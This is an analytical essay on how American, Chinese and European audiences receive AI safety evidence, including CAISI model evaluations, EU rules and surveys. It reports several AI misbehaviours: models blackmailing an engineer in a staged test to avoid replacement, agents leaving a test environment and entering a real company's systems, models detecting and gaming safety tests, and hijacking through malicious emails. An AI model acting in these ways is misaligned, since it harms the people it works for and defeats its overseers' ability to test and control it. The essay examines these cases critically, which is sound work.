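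The testers also tried to be fair to GLM-5.2. They checked their set-up by reproducing two of the developer's scores, and for mathematics they used a prompt from the developer that raised the model's scores by 5 to 10 per cent. The model resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models but less well than closed American ones.

Favourable test results for Chinese models may not reassure everyone. The House Homeland Security Committee warns in its report that these models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is technically plausible, because a model could behave well until it encountered a hidden trigger. But a reader who relies on that argument alone will discount every favourable test of a Chinese model and accept every unfavourable one. A Chinese tester could make the same argument about American models.

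### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind drew the most detailed technical criticism. The estimate comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI expresses ability in points, and every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. CAISI based its estimate on V4 Pro's level being close to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months before.

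Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three of the nine benchmarks account for most of the gap. CAISI's published scores confirm this.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Translating software into another programming language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
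| Average of the other six | 92% | 88% | 4 |

CAISI ran only some of the hacking challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the results for the rest. It keeps the programming test private and scores the abstract reasoning puzzles differently from the public leaderboard. It also gives equal weight to five subjects, so the single benchmarks for hacking and abstract reasoning each count as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. The contested hacking, programming and puzzle benchmarks therefore make up about half of V4 Pro's result.

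CAISI has a good answer to the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail, because it committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results. Private tests also prevent a developer from training a model on the answers. DeepSeek's model did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, where it looked about level with American models only two months old.

Other estimates are not far from CAISI's. Brand and Lambert cite an index from the research group Epoch AI on which the gap has stayed between three and seven months since early 2025. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its own technical paper, an admission against its interest that comes close to CAISI's figure. CAISI and Epoch differ more sharply over the trend, since CAISI's chart shows the gap widening and Epoch's index does not.

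*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. This figure and the eight-month gap can both be true because they use different units, so a newspaper in either country can choose an accurate figure that suits it. On six of CAISI's own benchmarks, the two models differed by only 4 points on average because both were close to full marks.

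Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI tested programming with a simple set-up and a fixed budget, instead of the specialised tools developers use. Brand thinks better tests would show the open models closer to the American frontier than CAISI's scores do, while Lambert thinks they would show the closed models further ahead.

### Replies from Beijing and from independent critics

Beijing's most prominent replies in 2026 were about a different accusation, distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. American officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

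On 8 September three American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". China's commerce ministry answered the next day, in the statement translated as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It complained of American "anxiety and double standards", Associated Press (2026) reported. The foreign ministry called the accusations smears and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Whether the ministries are right about distillation doesn't affect how much Kimi K3 could help people carry out cyberattacks.

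The harshest independent criticism of the 2025 evaluation came from Hartford, an American developer, who called the evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He discloses that he makes uncensored AI models, so he has a stake in how people judge models with few safeguards. Several of his criticisms are technical and deserve an answer whatever his motives.

| Hartford's criticism | Kind | How well it holds |
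|---|---|---|
| The tests found no spyware or backdoors | Technical | True, but the main security results were about hijacking and misuse |
| CAISI confused DeepSeek's own app with downloaded copies | Technical | Sound on privacy, but a downloaded model can also be hijacked |
| It made no comparison with other open models | Technical | Partly wrong, since gpt-oss is open-weight |
| Outsiders cannot check private benchmarks | Technical | True, though secrecy also prevents cheating |
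| CAISI tested for Chinese bias but not American bias | Technical and political | A fair objection to the political content test |
| The purpose was to protect American companies | Political | Lutnick's statement lends it support, but it leaves the scores unchanged |

Hartford advises people to run downloaded copies of the model on their own machines. This prevents data from reaching servers in China, but it does not prevent hijacking, because the malicious instructions arrive in the emails or documents that the model reads. For its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran downloaded copies of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models on its own servers, and warned that security results might differ on the developers' own services.

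The results of the political content test also depend on the language used. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, and an even smaller share in Spanish and Arabic. An American who tried it in English could therefore report in good faith that it was nearly uncensored.

The joint test of Kimi K3 has another technical limit that is easy to miss. The testers switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure the most those models could do. The test therefore found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it, but did not compare them with the safeguards that American customers encounter. The capability results are comparable, and the American models were the stronger attackers. In a simulated company network, the strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps of an attack, while Kimi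 K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network without active defenders.

Democrats and Republicans in Washington may both accept evidence about Chinese models more readily than evidence about American ones. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department about CAISI, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, quoted the Kimi K3 finding as a serious warning. A person can trust the testers' result and still worry about political control of the testers, and Khanna (2026) also cited reports that the White House had dismissed one head of the centre in April and that another had resigned in July.

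### Europe between rights and competitiveness

European institutions first approached AI mainly as a question of trust and fundamental rights. In 2019 experts appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which covered privacy, fairness and human oversight as well as technical safety. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, turned much of this into law. It bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants.

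Legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers loss of control, cyberattack, large-scale manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused.

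By then the Commission's priorities had begun to shift. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of its regulations. The next Commission gave one of its vice-presidents responsibility for "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on foreign technology. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans for large AI computing centres and dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

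In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on those dates in May 2026. The duties on developers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. The delay therefore mainly affected rules meant to protect individual rights, while Europe kept its rules on the dangers closest to AI safety.

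### American charges and European readings

American officials often describe European technology rules as trade barriers. In February 2025, Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, and a White House memorandum threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules burdened American companies. The US mission to the EU later urged the Commission to abandon the draft code of practice.

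The trade charge has some substance, because most companies that train models above the Act's threshold are American. But the threshold applies equally to French and Chinese developers. The charge also shifts the debate from whether a model is dangerous to whether a rule is fair to exporters, and someone can win that second debate without examining any test results.

The charge of European censorship mainly concerns the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States. Americans who hear the charge may apply it to the AI Act too, even though requiring tests of whether a model can help build a weapon does not restrict political speech.

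Americans and Europeans sometimes favour the same remedy without presenting it as agreement. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes how David Sacks rejected an approval process for AI models and argued that product liability already disciplined the companies. From 9 December 2026, European law will apply strict product liability to standalone software, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Sacks would presumably not call his position European, and describing it that way could put off some Americans who now agree with him.

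Europeans have little control over most of the models that American testers examine, and they often ask what the testers' government wants. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article in the German outlet The Decoder, reported CAISI's view of V4 Pro but added that the centre probably had a political agenda. It then compared the widening gap CAISI reported with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which showed a fairly steady gap. This is a reasonable way to handle a source with an interest, because the article checked the claim instead of dismissing it.

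The American export controls of June 2026, which cut European customers off from two Anthropic models, gave Europeans another reason to think about sovereignty. A European could accept every American finding about those models and conclude that Europe needs its own models rather than stricter rules for American ones.

### Declarations and reports shared between governments

Governments have tried to create statements and evidence that no single country owns. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Statements from later summits had different combinations of supporters.

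| Document | United States | Britain | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a government signed an AI summit declaration is a poor guide to how dangerous it thinks AI is. When the United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris, the American delegation objected to heavy regulation, and Britain complained that the text didn't address national security enough. The Paris and New Delhi texts also gave more space to access and economic benefits than the Bletchley Declaration did, so a government could sign them without taking a position on catastrophic risk.

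The International AI Safety Reports, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarise research rather than announce commitments. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated experts to advise on the first, published in January 2025. The American government declined to back the second, in February 2026, although American scientists worked on it. The lack of American backing makes it easier for an American politician to call the report foreign, though it doesn't weaken the evidence.

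Joint testing ties each government more closely to the result. When British and American testers published their findings on Kimi K3 together, a reader who distrusted CAISI could at least consider that a second government had endorsed them. Beijing could still see the findings as the work of two allies with a common interest. A similar test that included Chinese testers and covered one American and one Chinese model would be harder for either country to dismiss.

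Some technical problems already affect both countries. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting that they were in a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro reasoned that a scenario was probably fictional. If models behave better when they detect a test, American and Chinese evaluators will both publish results that make their models look safer than they are, whatever their governments want.

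### What citizens in seven countries prefer

The public is less divided than these disputes suggest. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents repeatedly chose between two imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

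People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs, so this figure understates the preference. The result implies that people chose safety about 6 times in 10 when a safety proposal was paired with an innovation proposal. The preference was similar whether the proposals concerned AI at work, in policing or in war.

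Left-right ideology made no clear difference to these choices or to general support for regulation. Perceived risk from AI mattered much more. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology through questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. Americans' answers to those questions are related to party loyalty but distinct from it, and no participant in the experiment saw a party or politician endorse a proposal. The result is therefore compatible with the party gaps in American polls.

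In Germany, by contrast, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found in *Understanding support for AI regulation* that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment. They analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023 and measured alignment by voting intention, which may capture loyalties that questions about ownership and equality miss. Support also depended strongly on whether people thought the planned European rules were adequate, so some of the political difference may have been about the EU rather than AI.

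Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but less than respondents elsewhere, and their preference was not statistically significant. If they had no preference, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't establish whether they prefer safety. They were also among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in fast-growing economies with large AI industries, such as China and India, may put more weight on growth.

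Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, also found Chinese participants more optimistic about AI than Germans. Yet risk weighed more heavily in the Chinese participants' overall judgements of AI than in the Germans'. With only 60 Chinese and 52 German volunteers, the study is too small to support strong conclusions about either country, but it suggests that people can be hopeful about AI and still take its dangers into account.

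Chinese respondents to the seven-country survey preferred national to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules, but China and the United States build most frontier models.

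## How four findings and warnings were received

Polls measure what people think of AI in general, but political coding concerns particular findings. Between June 2025 and September 2026, Americans argued publicly about two reports from Anthropic, a break-in by OpenAI's agents and a call by AI company leaders to slow down. A true swap test would require rerunning these arguments with a different source, which nobody can do. Real events sometimes offer a rough substitute, when someone with different interests raises the same objection or a critic hears similar news about another company. These comparisons help show whether an objection is about method, the source's interest, values or group loyalty.

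### Blackmail in a staged test

In 2025 Anthropic put its Claude Opus 4 model to work in a fictional company whose emails revealed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. In most runs the model threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real work usually offers other options.

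Members of Congress from both parties took such results seriously, even at the House Select Committee on the CCP's 2025 hearing about beating China, *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes how Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the blackmail. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, answered that safety testing might reduce the risks, and Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, telling the same hearing that AI from either country "should not be released until we know it's safe".

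About a year later, Trump adviser David Sacks called the study irresponsible in an interview described in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get a headline. He argued that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the scenario, so the model was following a kind of instruction. He added that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test.

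These methodological objections have some force. If researchers try 200 prompts and report the one that works, a rate of 96 per cent applies to that prompt, not to the model's usual behaviour. But other results were possible, since three of the models avoided blackmail in about a fifth of runs.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who have no obvious stake in American party politics, had already made a similar criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts lost support after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his sessions with a chimpanzee and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. AI researchers who rewrite a scenario until a model misbehaves could make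 the same mistake.

Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. The blackmail test is good evidence that the model can blackmail someone, but poor evidence that it tends to. They ask for control conditions, which here might mean giving the model the same emails without the plan to replace it. If it still threatened the engineer, the plan would not explain the threat.

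People without Sacks's politics share his objection, so it is more than party loyalty. But his conclusion goes further than theirs. He said that the AI "is not scheming", which flaws in the research can't show. Summerfield and colleagues think the research is too weak to support strong claims either way, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

People who accept a finding can also misread it. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, told the same channel that every model had broken into systems it had no permission to use. But in the scenario Nolan describes, Anthropic had given the model access to the emails.

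### A Chinese hacking campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) treated the report as fact. In a letter that month, the committee recognised Anthropic's "central role" in detecting and disrupting the activity, and asked Amodei to testify on 17 December. The request came from Andrew Garbarino, Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen, all Republicans, according to Briefly's *Anthropic CEO called to testify before Congress about Chinese AI cyberattack*. The article also quotes the argument that people alone cannot respond fast enough to machine-speed attacks.

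Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, was also alarmed and called for urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people seeking regulatory capture were playing him, using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Some security specialists objected on methodological grounds instead, complaining that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders recognise the attackers.

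The complaint about missing traces deserves an answer no matter who makes it. Other laboratories can repeat a blackmail test, but only Anthropic could see how the hackers had used Claude. LeCun's charge was that Anthropic had an interest in the matter, but so did he, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open models. Neither company's interest shows whether the campaign took place.

Republicans on the committee accepted a finding that was harder to check than the blackmail test. Group loyalty may have helped, because the attackers were Chinese. The proposed response, a hearing and better cyber defences, was also easy for them to accept because it did not require licences for AI companies. A cleaner comparison would keep the attack the same but make the attackers American criminals, or have Anthropic's report also recommend licensing.

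The report showed customers that criminals and spies could misuse Anthropic's product, but it also advertised the product's power and the company's vigilance. It supported Anthropic's position on foreign policy too. In Senate testimony on 2 December, Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security policy, focused mainly on access to advanced chips and argued that Biden had acted too slowly to protect America's lead. The report therefore deserves some credit for going partly against Anthropic's interest, but less than an admission from which the company had nothing to gain.

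### Agents that left a test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a cybersecurity test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed incidents involving its own models. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, wrote to both companies on 10 August. They asked how the AI systems had escaped and called for hearings in Congress.

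The questions to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, were mostly technical. The lawmakers asked whether Anthropic had checked its testing partner's environment and why the partner had not detected the incidents. They also asked whether the company would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself before adequate safeguards were in place.

The Democrats who wrote the letter questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI, even though conservatives often associate Anthropic with the Democratic Party. This is some evidence against party coding among those Democrats. The lack of Republican signatures is weak evidence of Republican disbelief. As the House minority, Democrats could not call hearings, so a public letter was one of their few tools.

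The incident also left less room to object to the source. The agents had entered the systems of a real company, which could confirm or dispute OpenAI's account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to play the incident down, although it might not have been able to keep it secret once another company was involved.

Most of the disagreement was about what the incident meant. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it would be easy to dismiss the incident because the damage was minimal or because only one company had failed. But he argued that similar, milder incidents had happened across the industry, and that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that such a group could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

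A person can accept that the break-in happened and still doubt that forecast. The break-in is evidence that agents can act outside a test in ways their developers did not intend, but it does not show how quickly their abilities will grow or how well defenders will keep up. When Trump complained in September about people raising "things that won't happen", he was responding to the forecast, not the break-in.

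### The call to slow down

Amodei published his forecast on 12 September as part of a proposal. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global deal. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported him, according to Garekar. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, notes that 1,134 employees of AI labs had also signed a letter in July asking the government to develop ways of pacing AI.

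Trump responded on 14 September with a series of posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Stan, *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026). Vice President Vance and Speaker Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

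Trump's reply is the clearest case of group loyalty among the four. He identified no fault in OpenAI's account or METR's investigation. He listed the warning among disputes that his supporters already saw as attacks on him, so accepting it would mean siding with his accusers. If the president is the only safeguard AI needs, asking for another is also a criticism of him.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for doubt, but if the rules would ruin the companies, their leaders are speaking against their own interest, which makes the warning more credible. A critic who treats their call for regulation as a reason for distrust has to argue that they would profit from the rules, as Sacks did.

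The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, during a public interview, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang had a clear financial interest in reassuring people, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need and stocks slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out. Someone who examines Amodei's motives but not Huang's applies a stricter standard to the unwelcome message, which is the kind of bias the swap test is designed to detect.

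### What Sacks objected to

Sacks's reply on 13 September was more careful than Trump's. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes Sacks telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote, adding that he would support them in slowing down if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it. He also told them to stop pretending they needed permission.

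| Objection | What it concerns | What would follow if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can slow down without permission | The remedy | One company needs no new law to act |
| They fear lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack | Interest | They think such an attack is possible |
| They want to suspend antitrust law and form a cartel | Interest | The proposal could protect them from competition |
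| METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff | Interest | METR's findings about Anthropic deserve less trust |
| The alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season | Interest and loyalty | Campaigners organised the publicity |

None of these would show that the models are safe. The remark about lawsuits even supports the warning, because a company has little to fear from liability unless its product can do serious damage. Liability also gives the company a financial reason to estimate the danger accurately.

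Sacks was right that any company could slow down alone, but a company that does so may lose customers and researchers to those that do not. Countries racing each other face the same problem. Constantin quotes Sacks as saying that the companies could "agree not to build it", but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and Sacks opposed an exemption. His position therefore allows companies to slow down separately but not to make a binding agreement to do so.

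A company that believes its own warning should accept some disadvantage without waiting for others, which offers a fair test of its sincerity. In September Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Such steps make the warning somewhat more credible, although admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down alone would be.

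### The regulatory capture charge

Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, set out the regulatory capture argument most fully in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He gave examples of industries that had gained from regulation, such as airlines, where the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major carrier in 40 years. These examples also answer Trump's question, since established companies may welcome rules that keep others out.

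Erickson disclosed at the end of the column that Claude, Anthropic's own model, had written nearly all of it at his request. A chatbot will usually make a case for whatever its user asks it to, so the column is not a confession by Anthropic, and readers should judge it on facts they can check. The charge depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

Erickson first claims that the rules would hurt small companies most. Audits cost much the same whatever a company's size, so a $5 million audit would take 0.05 per cent of annual revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 10 per cent from one earning $50 million. This is a sound argument against auditing every company, but it is much weaker against Amodei's proposal, which places evaluators only in frontier companies. Erickson also names Meta as the rival with most to lose, but Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the previous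 year and could easily pay for audits.

The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against rules on open models than against outside inspection, because restricting those models could remove cheap rivals to Claude. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks complained in March that Anthropic wanted companies to ask Washington's permission before releasing models or selling chips. In July he addressed the charge that Chinese open models contain stolen technology. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his argument that labelling these models as tainted would stop American companies from building on them, as the coding company Cursor had done.

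The next premise is that Anthropic would gain more than it lost. Erickson argues that a company that has never made an annual profit needs protection from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, instead sees a conflict of interest in Anthropic's success, noting that the company was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters and was preparing to sell shares. If both losses and profits count as signs of a selfish motive, no one can use the company's accounts to test the suspicion.

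Amodei's own words are better evidence. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By that account, Anthropic would lose little from a joint slowdown, so asking for one was hardly against its interest. But several competitors supported the call. If the plan had simply preserved Anthropic's lead, the companies trailing it would have had good reason to object, unless they all expected to gain an advantage over newcomers.

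Erickson also points to shared funding. He says Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has spent more than a billion dollars on AI safety advocacy. A fund that directs donations by Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor, supports groups that publicised an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September. These ties are a fair reason not to treat the groups as fully independent of one another. They do not show that the donors are insincere, since a person who fears AI might both fund campaigners and invest in the developer that seems most careful. Even Sacks conceded in March that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than commercial.

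Some of the supposed signs of coordination are weak. Erickson cites a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted the researcher's message, of which 76 per cent were foreign. The figure means little without a comparison, because a post with 165 million views on a worldwide platform would reach many foreigners even without coordination.

A company that would gain from regulation might warn of danger even if there were none. The more likely that is, the weaker its warning is as evidence. The likelihood depends on what the company could gain or lose, and on whether anyone could catch it exaggerating.

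| What the company published | Possible gain | Possible loss | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's blackmail rates | Support for regulation | Customers, since its model tied for the highest reported rate | Anyone who repeats the test |
| Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers | Support for limits on China's access to chips | Customers worried about misuse | The targets and intelligence agencies |
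| OpenAI's account of the break-in | Very little | Customers and lawsuits | Hugging Face and METR |
| Amodei's forecast for the next 6 to 12 months | Rules that suit Anthropic | Investors who believe it | Nobody until the time has passed |

The charge of regulatory capture should therefore lower belief in the forecast most and in the break-in least. A company's warning is a report against interest only if it actually reduces the company's sales and the company does not expect to make up the loss through favourable rules. A warning that frightens customers away from all AI companies equally harms each company less than an admission about its own product would.

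### Discounting on the left

The capture argument has supporters on the left too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Erickson, whose column was published two days later, shares Noah's suspicion of the companies' motives but draws the opposite conclusion about government, so they disagree mainly about values.

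Karpf accepts Amodei's claim that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but rejects the idea that Amodei should set the pace. Walker (2026), in *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, likewise defends the concerns and reports experts' view that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. Given the conflict of interest, both critics reasonably discount the source's proposal without dismissing its evidence.

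Democratic politicians also object to the company leaders' closeness to Trump. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes Ro Khanna, who complained that Altman wanted the world to accept some bad outcomes and said that billionaires could not be trusted to keep people safe. Senator Murphy wanted Democrats to make the industry's political money an election issue and "go on offense". He had taken Anthropic's hacking report seriously a year earlier, so his hostility to the industry did not depend on doubting its evidence.

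Closeness to a president can be a good reason for distrust, because a company that depends on the White House for contracts or favourable rules may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. This should make Democrats more sceptical of the company's reassurances, but not of warnings that contradict the president. Altman had met Trump at a Republican convention the week before the call to slow down, and then took a position that Trump attacked. Someone who dismissed Altman's warning only because he was close to Trump would be judging it by his associations, despite evidence that he was willing to disagree with Trump.

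Other critics on the left say that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored existing ones, including worker exploitation and the concentration of power. Khlaaf and Myers West later made a related complaint about "existential" risks. Such critics often add that warnings about all-powerful AI serve as advertising for the companies that build it.

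The complaint about distraction is partly a judgement about priorities, which a person can hold while accepting every test result, but it also includes a testable factual claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with about 10,800 people and found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. The experiments did not measure how legislators or research funders divide their time and money.

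The advertising argument is partly sound, since customers who hear that a model is dangerously capable also learn that it is capable. It fits the hacking report better than the blackmail test, because few businesses want an assistant that threatens its colleagues. It also fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. That incident made speculative harm harder to distinguish from present harm, because the agents had entered a real company's systems.

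A swap test for these critics is whether they treat reassurance from the same companies as equally self-serving. Quoting a chief executive's warning as proof that the industry is reckless, then calling the next warning marketing, would also suggest selective doubt. Both readings could be correct on different occasions, but the critic would need a reason for switching other than that it helped the argument.

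### How Anthropic came to look partisan

Anthropic reported two of the four cases and its chief executive began a third, so its reputation affects how people receive much of the evidence. It had long asked for regulation, which Republicans tend to resist more than Democrats. According to Basu, Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Chhabra, who had worked for Biden's National Security Council, was an obvious example. But he criticised Biden's record in his Senate testimony, which fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic simply repeats the Democratic position.

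Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in 2026 strengthened the association. ABC News reports that the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk after it refused to lift its safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute was over how the government may use a product, not over any finding. A Republican could still take it as proof that Anthropic opposed the administration, and a Democrat could take it as proof of the company's integrity. Neither conclusion helps much in judging whether Anthropic's tests are accurate, although the refusal shows that the company would risk government business for a principle.

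The export controls followed in June 2026. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan 2026) describes a letter in which House members from both parties asked why the administration had restricted Anthropic's models and whether rivals should expect the same. In September Trump named Amodei in his posts and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or "potentially bad" things. By then a Republican who followed politics closely had several cues to distrust the company before reading any of its research.

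In October, Anthropic gave people in both parties better reasons for distrust. Curi reports that Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published an account on the evening of Friday 9 October. One official accused it of "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

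A bill that Anthropic drafted caused further trouble. It would have overridden some state AI laws, a step the company had generally opposed, and it defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths. Anthropic answered that it opposed overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replaced them. State laws, including California's, had also used thresholds based on deaths. But a senior Anthropic policy official then backed away from parts of the bill, which left lawmakers unsure what the company wanted.

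OpenAI had similar difficulties. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York state assembly, called its policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Republicans complained more about tone. Senator John Curtis of Utah thought the industry was out of touch with ordinary Americans, and Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary". A company's shifting positions are a legitimate reason to doubt what it says about its aims, but a warning that is alarming or badly presented may still be true.

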